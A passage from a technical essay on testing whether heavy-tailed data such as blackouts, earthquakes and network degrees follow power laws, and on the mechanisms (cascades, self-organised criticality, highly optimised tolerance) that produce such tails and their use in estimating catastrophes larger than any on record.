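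The tests could almost never rule out the log-normal. The power law fitted reliably better only for web downloads, where it had already failed the goodness-of-fit test. The log-normal fitted reliably better for earthquakes, fires, telephone calls, website hits and website links, and the other eighteen comparisons were undecided. These included word frequencies, where the comparison gave a p of 0.69, so even the single "good" rating seems generous. The power law fitted reliably better than the exponential in every data set except blackouts, religious denominations and email address books. The results are therefore strong evidence that most of these tails are heavier than exponential, but weak evidence that any is a pure power law.

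### The meaning of "with cut-off"

"With cut-off" means that a power law multiplied by e^(−λx) fits reliably better than the pure power law. At x = 10/λ, this factor divides the density by about 22,000. The improvement counts as reliable if the log-likelihood rises by at least about 1.35. It rose by 24.4 for earthquakes and 5.0 for fires, but by only 0.8 for wars and less than 0.1 for terrorist attacks. Clauset and colleagues ran the goodness-of-fit simulation only for the pure power law, so the label does not show that the version with a cut-off would pass it. In each of these ten cases, another distribution, such as the log-normal or the stretched exponential, also fitted well.

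The solar flare data passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 1.00 but were still labelled "with cut-off". The two results are compatible because the test uses the KS distance, which is insensitive to the largest events. This makes the test weakest in the part of the distribution that contains the catastrophes. The flare data have 1,711 events in the tail, so removing the ten largest would change the distance by only about 0.006, which is less than chance usually produces in a sample of that size.

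Two bloggers drew opposite lessons from the same tables. In *Rah Power Laws* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson saw "resounding support for power laws", because only three data sets had less than moderate support when he counted "with cut-off" as support. He concluded that wars, earthquakes and solar flares were the most worrying, since their tail indices are below 1, which means that a few huge events do most of the harm. Shalizi replied in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012) that forecasts of a mega-disaster depend on the tail being a pure power law, and that the data for fires, flares and earthquakes clearly favour a cut-off. He wrote that the data for wars neither rule out a power law nor support one.

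Hanson accepted that the cut-offs made the worst cases less likely, but still thought people had to consider those cases. Shalizi has the better reading of the tables. Weak support for a power law makes the fitted curve poor evidence about how probable an enormous war is, but it does not make such a war improbable.

### Whether an exact power law is too strict

The largest application of the test has been to the degrees of nodes in networks. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Researchers call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. The idea became popular after Barabási and Albert found power-law degrees in three networks in 1999. They attributed the pattern to preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

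Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 network data sets in *Scale-free networks are rare*. Some of these, such as networks with directed links, yield several degree distributions, so a data set meets a criterion in the table if at least half of its distributions do, unless stated otherwise.

| Category | Requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Power law passes the goodness-of-fit test | 29% |
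| Weak | Also at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Strong | Also α̂ between 2 and 3, and no rival fits reliably better | 10% |
| Strongest | Meets the "strong" criteria for nearly all its distributions | 4% |
| Super-weak | No rival fits reliably better, whether or not the power law passes | 46% |
| Not scale-free | Neither "weakest" nor "super-weak" | 49% |

The log-normal fitted reliably better than the power law in 48% of the networks and reliably worse in 12%. Even the thin-tailed exponential fitted better more often than worse, by 41% to 33%. "Strong" networks are rare partly because of how the category is defined. In Broido and Clauset's 2018 preprint, which used nearly the same data, accepting a cut-off raised the "strong" share only from 10.6% to 11.4%, but dropping the limits on α̂ as well raised it to 23%.

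Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, answered the preprint by rejecting its definition of a power law. Real networks grow through a mixture of noisy processes, they argued, so expecting an exact power law is like expecting Newton's laws to give perfectly clean results on Earth, where there is friction. Even preferential attachment produces an exact power law only in the limit of very large degrees. They therefore count a distribution as a power law if

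P(X ≥ x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−b),

where ℓ(x) is any slowly varying function, which means that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for every t > 0. A constant qualifies, and so does a logarithm. Statisticians call such distributions regularly varying.

Voitalov and colleagues then estimated the shape parameter ξ = 1/b with three methods from extreme value theory, all of which converge to the right value for any regularly varying distribution. They called a network power-law if all three estimates exceeded ¼, which corresponds to α below 5. They describe this threshold as completely arbitrary. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks in their collection were power-law.

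Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no hypothesis test is possible for the broader definition, because a regularly varying distribution can have any shape up to some enormous size and become a power law only beyond it. However large the sample, some distributions that meet the definition will look nothing like power laws, and some that don't will be easy to mistake for them. For example, a log-normal with σ = 2 has a true ξ of zero, but for the largest 5% of a very large sample, two of the three methods (the Hill and Moments estimators) give about 0.84 and 0.70, far above the threshold.

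The definition also leaves out much of what a forecaster needs. Suppose that, for severities x ≥ 1, one kind of accident has P(X ≥ x) = 1/x and another has P(X ≥ x) = (1 + ln x)/x. Both have a tail index of 1. The probability that an accident reaches at least 1,000 units is 1 in 1,000 for the first kind and about 1 in 126 for the second.

The original test may be less strict in practice than its critics suggest. In the preprint, Broido and Clauset applied their method to artificial networks, and it correctly rejected purely random ones and classified those grown by preferential attachment as scale-free, even though the degrees of the latter do not follow an exact power law. But Voitalov and colleagues found that the fitting routine estimated exponents much less accurately when the power law was impure, as it is under preferential attachment, so accepting a distribution as a power law does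 not guarantee a good estimate of its exponent.

Another reply uses the size of the network. A node cannot have more links than there are other nodes, so a power law in a finite network must stop at some maximum, which should rise predictably as the network grows. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) took random samples of nodes to make smaller versions of each network, and found that many networks' degree distributions matched after rescaling. *Scale-freeness under node removal* (2026) uses this method to grade networks by how closely the rescaled curves agree, though it takes its lower cut-off from the KS rule. Comparing different sizes gives evidence that a single distribution cannot provide. To do the same for accidents, an analyst would need records from similar systems of different sizes.

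Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that the subject need not be controversial if researchers adjust their terminology. That seems largely right, because the two groups ask different questions. Broido and Clauset ask whether a power law describes the observed degrees, while Voitalov and colleagues ask how the distribution would behave in the limit. Anyone estimating the probability of a particular large loss needs an answer to the first question, because the loss has a finite size.

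### Correlated events and very large samples

The test assumes that events are independent, and it can wrongly reject a power law when they are not. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, demonstrated this with artificial series in which each value depended on the one before, but the values in the long run followed a power law with α = 1.5 between 1 and 1,000. At a threshold of 0.05, the test should have rejected about 5% of these series, but it rejected nearly all of them. Correlated data contain less information than the same number of independent observations, so they stray further from the true curve, and the test counts the extra distance as evidence against the power law.

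To correct for this, they estimate how many events must pass before two observations become independent, divide the sample size by that number, and run the test on a random subsample of the resulting size. In the artificial series, 100,000 values amounted to about 245 independent ones, and with subsamples of that size the test rejected at the correct rate of 5%.

Gerlach and Altmann also used this method to test the Gutenberg–Richter law on 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California. Under this law, earthquake magnitudes follow an exponential distribution, which is equivalent to a power law for energy because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. The test rejected the law when applied to the full data set. But correlations lasted for up to 791 earthquakes, which leaves about 75 independent observations, and with so few the test no longer rejected the law. It would reject the law only if the correlations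 faded within about 100 earthquakes, or 20 days.

This supports the power law less than it seems to, because a sample of 75 is seldom large enough to reject any law. Gerlach and Altmann acknowledge that failing to reject a law never confirms it. Correlation also doesn't explain every rejection, since a power law for the links between the large networks that make up the internet failed even after the correction. Still, correlation is likely to be a serious problem for any list of accidents in which one underlying fault causes many entries.

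Another difficulty is that large databases invariably make deviations from a statistical law statistically significant, according to the monograph *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024). *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) gives an example, using the separate amounts of bitcoin available to spend at a given moment. In one snapshot, the fitted power law covered 45,780 amounts and had a KS distance of 0.031. None of 2,500 synthetic data sets was that far from its own fitted curve, so the test rejected the power law. It also rejected the log-normal and the power law with a cut-off, even though each was fitted above its own best lower cut-off.

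The seven losses in the earlier worked example had a KS distance of 0.12, four times as large, and would easily have passed. A p-value depends on the sample size as well as on how far the data depart from the model. With tens of thousands of events, the size of the gap and its position in the tail are more informative than the p-value. An insurer may not care about a gap among moderate losses but would care about a shortage of very large ones.

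### Where the fitted range begins and ends

*Non-characteristic Half-lives in Radioactive Decay* (Corral, Font and Camacho, 2011) reports a more basic fault in the procedure, which rejected the power law even for synthetic data drawn from one. Corral and Anna Deluca explain why in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*. Lowering x_min adds data, and more data tend to reduce the KS distance. The rule for choosing x_min works only if the added data depart from the power law strongly enough to outweigh that reduction, which is not guaranteed. When they don't, the rule puts x_min well below the point where the power law begins, and the fit includes events that don't follow the power law.

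Corral and Deluca prefer to try many ranges, calculate a p-value for each, and keep the widest range whose p-value exceeds a threshold such as 0.20. This makes good use of the data if a power law is present, but it is a lenient test of whether one is. A search through many ranges will often find one that passes, if only because it contains few events. They acknowledge that the p-value for a fixed range is not the p-value for the whole search.

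The direction of the error in x_min probably varies with the data, since Belzile and Davison report that the KS rule tends to set this threshold too high. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) reports that fits to networks are still biased.

The choice of lower cut-off can greatly affect the conclusions. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) compares a log-normal with a truncated power law for the distances that each of 200 people travelled. With a cut-off of 0.25 km, the log-normal fit better for 72% of them, and 17.5% of cases were inconclusive. With a cut-off of 1 km, it fit better for only 30.5%, and 48.5% were inconclusive. The log-normal fit better more often than the truncated power law at every cut-off, so the overall finding held. But a fixed cut-off and one chosen by the KS rule gave the same classification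 in only 43.6% of cases.

Aschwanden's *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) objects that Clauset and colleagues discard small events arbitrarily. The objection is unfair, because the KS rule also sets the cut-off from the data. Aschwanden instead fits a modified power law that flattens out at small sizes, and re-examines nine of the phenomena that Newman and Clauset and colleagues studied. The results are similar, with most of the data deviating significantly from an ideal power law. The largest deviations occur at the largest sizes, where the system's limits take effect.

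Those limits also affect the estimate of the exponent. The formula for α̂ assumes that severity has no maximum. Hanel, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2016), in *Fitting Power-laws in empirical data with estimators that work for all exponents*, argue that practically all real data have one, and derive an estimator that allows for it. They consider the original formula excellent for α between 1.5 and 3.5, but theirs works for any exponent, including values below 1. With a maximum of x_max and continuous data, the best estimate satisfies

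1/(α − 1) − ln(x_max/x_min) / [(x_max/x_min)^(α−1) − 1] = (1/n) Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

For the seven losses, assuming a maximum of 100 units lowers α̂ from 1.70 to 1.55. An analyst who ignores a real ceiling will therefore tend to overestimate α, and so underestimate how common large events below the ceiling are. But Corral and Deluca note that the maximum likelihood estimate of the ceiling is the largest value observed. For the seven losses, that estimate is 40 units, which would mean no loss could exceed the worst one so far.

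### Fits without a mechanism

Hanson wrote his post in response to a complaint in a *Science* article that scientists almost always know too little about the mechanisms behind reported power laws for the laws to be useful. His defence dealt with the statistical evidence but did not answer this complaint. Clauset and colleagues partly agree with the complaint. They advise looking for a theoretical reason to prefer one distribution when the power law, the log-normal and the stretched exponential all fit.

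The fit provides no such reason, because different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. Broido and Clauset point out that several processes besides preferential attachment produce power-law degrees, and that some variants of preferential attachment do not. A power law in a network is therefore weak evidence about how the network grew.

A power law can also appear for uninteresting reasons. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a power law if the quantities already have power-law tails with b below 2, but sums of independent log-normals tend towards a normal distribution because their variance is finite. Hanson therefore goes too far in repeating the *Science* article's claim that sums of heavy-tailed quantities generically tend towards a power law. Mixing different distributions is a more general problem. The study of human mobility, as its title indicates, attributes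 the apparent power law in travel distances to such mixing. A database that pools many kinds of failure could likewise show a power law that describes none of them, and the fitted exponent would change with the mix.

An insurer can use a fitted curve without knowing the mechanism behind it to estimate how often losses fall within the range already observed, as long as the process producing them stays the same. The data cannot show that the curve continues beyond that range, so the case for extending it has to rest on knowledge of the process.

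### When the exact form matters

Clauset and colleagues point out that network engineers who plan capacity may only need to know how heavy the tail is. Forecasts of events larger than any in the existing data, however, depend on the tail's exact form. The largest blackout in the record affected 7.5 million customers. Under the fitted power law, a given blackout has about a 1 in 480 chance of affecting at least 10 million. With 11 recorded blackouts a year, that means one about every 43 years, or anywhere from 14 to 135 years if α̂ is off by one standard error. The comparison did not reliably exclude an exponential tail, and the published averages imply that the best-fitting exponential would put the same probability below 1 in 6 million, or less than one such blackout in 500,000 years.

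Few engineers would choose the exponential, since it makes even the 7.5-million-customer blackout very improbable. The log-normal is a more plausible alternative because it fits the blackout data as well as the power law does. Its forecast would probably lie between those of the other two.

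## How complex systems produce heavy tails

When there isn't enough data to tell a power law from a log-normal, knowing what process produced the losses may give a reason to prefer one. Of the many processes researchers have proposed to explain heavy tails, the most relevant to accidents involve failures that trigger other failures, harm that grows until someone stops it, protection designed for expected shocks, and harm that rises steeply near a threshold.

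The sum of many small independent effects is approximately normal, so it has thin tails, meaning that totals far above the average are extremely rare. Suppose a system has 1,000 components, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. Ten fail on an average day. The chance that 30 or more fail is about 1 in 5 million, because so many unrelated failures would have to coincide.

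If the effects multiply instead, their logarithms add, and the result is approximately log-normal. In Newman's example, 100 random factors each typically raise or lower the product by a factor of about e. The logarithm of the product then has a standard deviation of about 10, and the product's distribution looks like a power law over more than four orders of magnitude.

### Cascades

In a cascade, one failure makes others more likely. The simplest model is a branching process, in which each failure directly causes a random number of further failures, with mean m. It assumes that m stays the same throughout the cascade and that each failure causes others independently of the rest.

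One initial failure causes m others on average, those cause m² more, and so on. For m < 1, the mean size of the cascade is therefore

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

The distribution around that mean is very uneven. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that a cascade contains exactly x failures, including the first, is

P(X = x) = e^(−mx) · (mx)^(x−1) / x!

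Replacing the factorial with Stirling's approximation gives, for large x,

P(X = x) ≈ x^(−3/2) · e^(−x/x_c) / (m√(2π)), where x_c = 1/(m − 1 − ln m).

This is a power law with α = 3/2 and an exponential cut-off at about x_c. As m approaches 1, x_c grows roughly as 2/(1 − m)², much faster than the mean does. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) uses the same form for cascades in a power grid, and notes that α = 3/2 holds at m = 1 for a very general class of branching processes.

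The exponent comes from a random walk. An engineer could trace a cascade by examining its failures one at a time and keeping a list of those still to examine. Each step removes one failure from the list and adds the failures it caused, m on average. The cascade ends when the list is empty. If m = 1, the list neither grows nor shrinks on average, and Newman shows that the number of steps such a walk takes to reach zero follows a power law with α = 3/2. If m < 1, the list shrinks on average, which makes very long cascades exponentially rare.

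| m | Mean size | x_c | At least 10 failures | At least 100 | At least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 in 73 | 1 in 57 billion | less than 1 in 10^87 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 187 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,900 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 60 |

A cascade with m = 0.9 has the same mean number of failures as the system of 1,000 independent components, but it reaches 30 failures about 1 time in 14 instead of 1 in 5 million. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a cascade of at least 10 failures only about a third more likely, but a cascade of at least 1,000 about 1,700 times as likely. A rise in m may therefore be hard to detect from a record of mostly small cascades.

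When m is greater than 1, a cascade may still die out early, but otherwise it grows until it runs out of components. Dobson and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 1,000 components, each of which fails when its load exceeds 1. A small disturbance starts the cascade, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load of every other component. With an average initial load of 0.6, m is 0.5 and the tail is roughly exponential. At 0.8, m is 1 and a power law appears, with α of about 1.4. At 0.9, m is 2, and all 1,000 components fail in 80% of runs. In most of the rest nothing fails, and no run ends with an intermediate number of failures. The total failures form a separate peak, much like the extreme events that the physicist Didier Sornette calls dragon kings.

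Several things can break the power law. Barriers that divide a system into isolated parts limit a cascade to one part. Operators who intervene during a cascade lower m as the cascade grows, so the power law cuts off at a smaller size. The exponent holds only if the number of failures that each failure causes has a finite variance, which may not be true in a network where a few components have a very large number of connections.

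### Blackouts as a test

Power grids are the best-studied case. When a transmission line fails, its power flows through other lines, sometimes far away, and may overload them. The effects are stronger when the grid is heavily loaded, because the remaining lines have less spare capacity. One such cascade cut off 7.5 million customers in north-western America in August 1996, and another cut off 50 million people in the north-east in August 2003.

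Dobson and colleagues collect density exponents (α) from several countries. For energy not delivered to customers, α is 1.6 in Sweden and New Zealand and 1.8 in China. For power lost, it is 1.7 in Norway, 1.9 in China and 2.0 in North America. Simulations of grids at their critical loading, where mean blackout size starts to rise sharply, give exponents of 1.5 to 1.6. The most realistic simulation used a 1,000-node model of a European grid.

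The agreement with 3/2 is suggestive but loose. Researchers often estimated these exponents from the slopes of log-log plots. Clauset and colleagues used maximum likelihood instead and got a higher exponent, 2.3, for the number of customers affected by American blackouts. The theory also predicts the number of components that fail, not the harm to customers. Lines often fail without loss of supply, and if harm rises less than in proportion to the number of failures, its exponent will be higher than 3/2. Several simulations based on the physics of power flow provide stronger evidence, because they produce both a critical loading and a power law near it.

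If the theory is right, halving the number of initial failures halves the rate of cascades of every size, whereas reducing m from 0.99 to 0.9 hardly affects small cascades but nearly eliminates those with 1,000 failures or more. Dobson and colleagues propose estimating m from records of how failures spread and setting an operating limit on how close it can get to 1, alongside the limits on voltage and temperature.

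### Drift towards the critical point

A branching process produces a long power law only if m is close to 1, the value physicists call the critical point. The model does not explain why m would be that close. The survey *Complex Systems* (2011) describes critical points alone as a poor explanation for natural power laws, because real systems are not normally at a critical point.

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld suggested in 1987 that some systems move to the critical point by themselves, whatever state they start in. They called this self-organised criticality. It requires a slow process that pushes the system towards the critical point and large events that push it back. These events must be over quickly compared with the slow process.

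Newman explains the idea with a model of forest fires by Drossel and Schwabl. Trees appear at random on the squares of a grid, and lightning occasionally strikes a square and burns the whole connected cluster. While trees are sparse, fires stay small and the forest becomes denser. Once the density reaches a critical value of about 59% of squares, a cluster spans the whole grid. Lightning soon burns that cluster and makes the forest sparse again. On a large grid, the density stays close to the critical value.

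Clusters at a critical point have no typical size. Changing the unit in which one measures them therefore only multiplies the distribution by a constant. For every c > 0,

p(cx) = g(c) · p(x),

where g(c) does not depend on x. Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives x · p′(x) = g′(1) · p(x), and the only solutions are power laws, with α = −g′(1). This argument gives the shape of the distribution but not its exponent. In simulations of the forest-fire model α is 1.19 ± 0.01, which differs from 3/2 because fires on a flat grid do not branch independently.

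Similar feedback could bring m close to 1. Suppose that m rises by u between one cascade and the next, as people load the system more heavily, and that repairs lower it by v for each component that failed. Ignoring random fluctuations, the two effects balance when v/(1 − m) = u, so

m = 1 − v/u.

If v is 1% of u, m settles at 0.99. If engineers respond more strongly, so that v is half of u, m settles at 0.5 and large cascades practically disappear. So m drifts close to 1 only if people respond weakly to each failure compared with the pressure to use the system harder. Engineers can prevent the drift by strengthening the system before it fails.

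Dobson and colleagues argue that power grids meet these conditions. Demand growth of about 2% a year reduced spare capacity, and engineers strengthened the lines involved in each blackout. In a simulation with both processes, average line loading settled at about 70% of capacity, and the blackout sizes had a power-law range similar to that in the North American data. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) also found that 15 years of North American blackouts had statistical properties like those of a simulated sandpile known to self-organise this way. These data are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, and Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to such an equilibrium.

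The theory implies that safety measures that prevent small failures can make large ones more common. In one simulation, Dobson and colleagues prevented overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded. Small outages became rarer, but the grid settled into a new equilibrium in which large outages were more common than before. Dobson and colleagues compare this with putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until one fire becomes enormous. The effect depends on the slow feedback, so a model with fixed m would not show it.

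### Growth until a random stop

Some harms grow steadily until someone stops them. Suppose an event starts with a severity of 1 unit, grows exponentially at rate g, and stops at a random time T, so that its final severity is X = e^(gT). Suppose also that the chance of stopping in the next moment is always the same, at rate s, however long the event has lasted. Then P(T ≥ t) = e^(−st), and

P(X ≥ x) = P(T ≥ ln x / g) = e^(−s · ln x / g) = x^(−s/g).

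This is a power law with tail index b = s/g. It arises because the probability that an event is still going falls exponentially with time, while its severity grows exponentially. *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) proposes this mechanism as an explanation for power laws in many fields.

If s = 1 and g = 2 per hour, harm doubles about every 21 minutes and an event lasts an hour on average. The tail index b is then 0.5, so the mean is infinite. The median event causes 4 units of harm, but 1 in 10 causes at least 100, 1 in 100 at least 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 at least a million. Doubling the stopping rate to 2 per hour raises b to 1 and makes an event of at least 10,000 units 100 times less likely. The mean is finite only if people stop events at a higher rate than harm grows (s > g).

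A guaranteed time limit on the event truncates the tail. If something always ends the event within five hours, severity cannot exceed e^10, or about 22,000 units, and the mean is about 296. With a three-hour limit, the maximum is about 400 and the mean about 39. The probability of exceeding any given severity below the maximum does not change.

Gong, Liu and colleagues, in *On the Tails of Web File Size Distributions*, think that this makes the mechanism unrealistic in engineering, where every process must end at some finite time. They are right that a finite end time cuts off the tail at very large x, but the cutoff matters only if it is low enough to exclude the losses that concern the planner. In this example, a guaranteed stop after 24 hours would still allow losses of up to about 10^21 units, so something else, such as running out of things to damage, would limit the harm first.

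The stopping rate may also depend on severity. Large events are often easier to notice. If the stopping rate is s · x instead of s, where x is the current severity, the same calculation gives

P(X ≥ x) = e^(−(s/g)(x − 1)),

which is exponential. With s = 1 and g = 2 as before, the chance of reaching 100 units falls from 1 in 10 to less than 1 in 10^21. A power law of this kind therefore needs events that remain about as hard to stop as they grow. Slower than exponential growth also breaks it. If harm rises in proportion to time, for example, a constant stopping rate produces an exponential tail.

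Reed and Hughes show that the power-law tail remains when growth varies randomly and when the event consists of units that multiply and die at random, although the exponent may change. Their evidence consists mainly of roughly straight log-log plots of quantities such as city sizes, incomes, computer file sizes and surname frequencies, and such plots do little to identify a cause.

### Protection against expected shocks

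Good design can also produce a heavy tail, through a mechanism that Carlson and Doyle (1999) call highly optimized tolerance. They suggest that designers with limited resources protect mainly against the shocks they expect most, which leaves the system open to large losses from rare ones.

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, give a short derivation. Suppose a shock of type i has probability p_i, and that spending an amount q_i on protection against it limits the loss to L_i = q_i^(−k), for some k > 0. The designer has a fixed total to spend and wants the lowest expected loss, Σ p_i · L_i. At the best allocation, moving a little protection from one shock to another brings no gain, so the marginal benefit

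k · p_i · q_i^(−(k+1))

is the same for every shock. It follows that q_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(k+1)), and L_i to p_i^(−k/(k+1)). If k = 1 and one shock is 100 times as likely as another, it gets 10 times as much protection, and the rarer shock does 10 times as much damage when it comes. The large loss is not a mistake, because spending more to prevent it would raise the expected loss elsewhere.

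Rearranging the result gives a shock probability proportional to L^(−(1+1/k)). The severity distribution also depends on how many types of shock there are at each severity. If the types are spread evenly over severities, the tail index is b = 1/k. If each type is rarer than the last by a constant factor, it is b = 1 + 1/k. With k = 2, the mean is infinite in the first case and finite in the second.

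Carlson and Doyle's main example is a forester who plants trees and leaves firebreaks between them. In a shorter paper with the same main title, they simulated this on a 32-by-32 grid, with sparks much more common in one corner. The best layouts had many firebreaks in that corner and large unbroken blocks of trees elsewhere. On average, more than 90% of the forest survived, but the fire sizes had a power-law tail, even though the probability of a spark fell off as fast as a normal distribution.

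These layouts are also fragile. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread into the next block. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest instead of where the forester expected them, large fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest does much worse on average but is not sensitive to where the sparks land.

How well the model fits real fires depends on which version is used. Doyle and Carlson set k equal to the number of dimensions, so a forest has k = 2 and b = ½, which closely matches data on 4,284 fires on land run by the US Fish and Wildlife Service. But Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the forest model and got b = 3/2, which they note is quite different from the ½ measured for real fires. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense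 and Sparse Resource Regimes*, reconcile the two results. In a one-dimensional model, they found the higher exponent for small events, where barriers are dense, and the lower one for large events, where barriers are sparse. Because the mechanism can produce very different exponents, a match with one of them is only modest support for it.

*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume other power laws to derive their own. The derivation does assume a power law between protection and loss, but that relationship depends on geometry or engineering, and one can check it without knowing how often losses occur. The assumption also limits where the result applies. If losses grow only logarithmically as protection is withdrawn, as happens in data compression, the same optimisation gives an exponential tail.

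The heavy tail also depends on the designer caring only about the expected loss. When Newman and colleagues made the forester averse to large losses, the optimal layout produced a truncated tail. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average share of the forest that survived fell only from 0.904 to 0.888, even when the forester was strongly averse to risk. They caution that the drop could be larger in other models. Still, the result suggests that a heavy tail from this source is partly a design choice, which designers can sometimes reverse with little increase in average losses.

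### Severity near a threshold

A power law can also arise without any interaction between failures. Let Y be a system's safety margin, such as its spare capacity, and suppose that an event's severity is X = Y^(−γ), with γ > 0, so that harm grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. Suppose also that Y has a positive probability density f(0) at zero. For large x,

P(X ≥ x) = P(Y ≤ x^(−1/γ)) ≈ f(0) · x^(−1/γ).

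The tail index is therefore b = 1/γ, and α = 1 + 1/γ. Only the density of Y at zero matters, so even a thin-tailed margin produces a heavy-tailed severity.

Newman tested the case γ = 1 on a standard computer model of a magnet, measuring the fractional change in magnetisation between successive readings. That change is very large when the magnetisation is close to zero. He estimated α to be 1.98 ± 0.04, compared with a predicted value of 2.

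For a more practical example, suppose that the m of a cascade varies from day to day and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected size of a cascade that starts on a given day is 1/(1 − m), which is at least x with probability 1/x. The tail of individual cascade sizes also has b = 1, compared with b = ½ when m stays at 1. A system that comes close to the critical point often enough can therefore produce a power law without drifting towards that point.

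The mechanism does not produce a heavy tail if the system never gets close to the threshold. With γ = 1 and a margin Y that never falls below 0.01, severity cannot exceed 100. If the margin can reach zero but its density falls to zero there in proportion to Y, the tail index doubles to 2/γ. If severity grows only as −ln Y as the margin shrinks, the tail is exponential.

Newman considers the objection that this mechanism, too, derives one power law by assuming another. He replies that the derivation is not trivial, because it starts from a physical relationship and ends with a probability distribution. This is a good reply for safety purposes, because engineers can often measure how harm depends on a margin long before they see the worst events.

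### The same curve from different causes

Each of these mechanisms can produce a power law with α = 1.5, so event sizes alone are not enough to tell which one was responsible, however good the fit.

| Mechanism | One way to get α = 1.5 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | m close to 1 | Logs in which each failure causes about one more |
| Self-organised criticality | Feedback that keeps m close to 1 | Safety margins that shrink again after upgrades |
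| Growth until a random stop | g = 2s | Exponential growth, with a stopping rate that does not depend on size or age |
| Highly optimised tolerance | k = 2, with types of shock spread evenly over severities | Large losses from rare shocks with little protection |
| Severity near a threshold | γ = 2 | Harm that rises steeply as a measured margin shrinks |

Dobson and colleagues report that Stubna and Fowler fitted highly optimised tolerance to the same North American blackout data that others had explained by self-organised criticality. Stubna and Fowler assumed that blackouts spread along a line, which gives b = 1, and adjusted two parameters to match the data on power lost and customers disconnected. The fit improved when they allowed for designers misallocating some of the protection, but this added freedom also makes the model harder to test.

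Small changes to a mechanism can also change the distribution it produces. A product of many random factors is approximately log-normal, but Gong and colleagues point out that it becomes a power law if something keeps the product from falling below a fixed minimum. Noisy growth produces a log-normal if every event stops growing at the same age, and a power law if events stop at a constant random rate. A plausible argument that severity arises through multiplication is therefore not enough to choose between the two distributions.

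Gong and colleagues conclude that engineers should ignore the extreme tail and study the middle of the distribution, which they call the waist. That may suit web traffic, but for catastrophes, the fragility of the mechanisms is a reason to check their premises directly rather than ignore extreme events.

Other observations can distinguish between mechanisms that fitting a distribution cannot. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), self-organised criticality and highly optimised tolerance differ mainly in how they explain large events. Under self-organised criticality, a large event can begin exactly like a small one, and it grows because the whole system is close to the critical point. Under highly optimised tolerance, large events come from shocks that the designers considered unlikely or from design flaws. Investigators can look for this difference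 in the histories of individual accidents.

Doyle and Carlson propose a further test, because highly optimised tolerance predicts heavier tails in systems with more dimensions, while critical models predict lighter ones. They report that brush fires in rugged parts of California, where the terrain confines fires more than in an ordinary forest, have a lighter tail than forest fires, as highly optimised tolerance predicts. But they compare only a few data sets, which may differ in other ways.

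Identifying the cause matters because different causes need different remedies. A guaranteed shutdown after an hour limits harm that grows slowly, but is useless against a cascade that ends in seconds. Preventing small failures helps if m is fixed, but may lead to larger failures if operators use the improved record to justify heavier loads. An engineer cannot determine which outcome to expect from a fitted exponent, because it is the same in both cases.

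## Estimating events larger than any on record

A fitted tail assigns a probability to events of every size, including sizes that no one has seen. Multiplying the number of events above x_min by the exceedance probability at x gives the expected number of events at least as large as x. A small error in the exponent distorts this estimate more the further x lies from the data.

### The September 11 attack

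Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to the 547 terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006 that killed at least 12 people, with α̂ = 2.4 ± 0.2. The power law passed their goodness-of-fit test, though a log-normal fitted about as well. The worst attack on record, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people. Under the fit, the expected number of attacks at least that deadly is

547 × (2,749/12)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.27.

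If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one attack of that size is 1 − e^(−0.27), or about 24%, so it was unlikely but not very surprising. Moving α by one standard error raises the chance to 55% or lowers it to 9%, depending on the direction. The table gives the expected number of attacks over the same 38 years for several sizes.

| Deaths | α = 2.2 | α = 2.4 | α = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
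| At least 500 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| At least 2,749 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| At least 27,490 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| At least 8 billion | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 240 billion |

The estimates for α = 2.2 and α = 2.6 differ by a factor of (x/x_min)^0.4, which is about 4 for an attack with 500 deaths, 9 for one the size of September 11, and 3,400 for one that kills everyone. Most of the error in α comes from not knowing x_min, the point where the tail begins. If x_min were known to be 12, the standard error of α would be only 0.06, and the expected number of attacks the size of September 11 would be between about 0.20 and 0.38.

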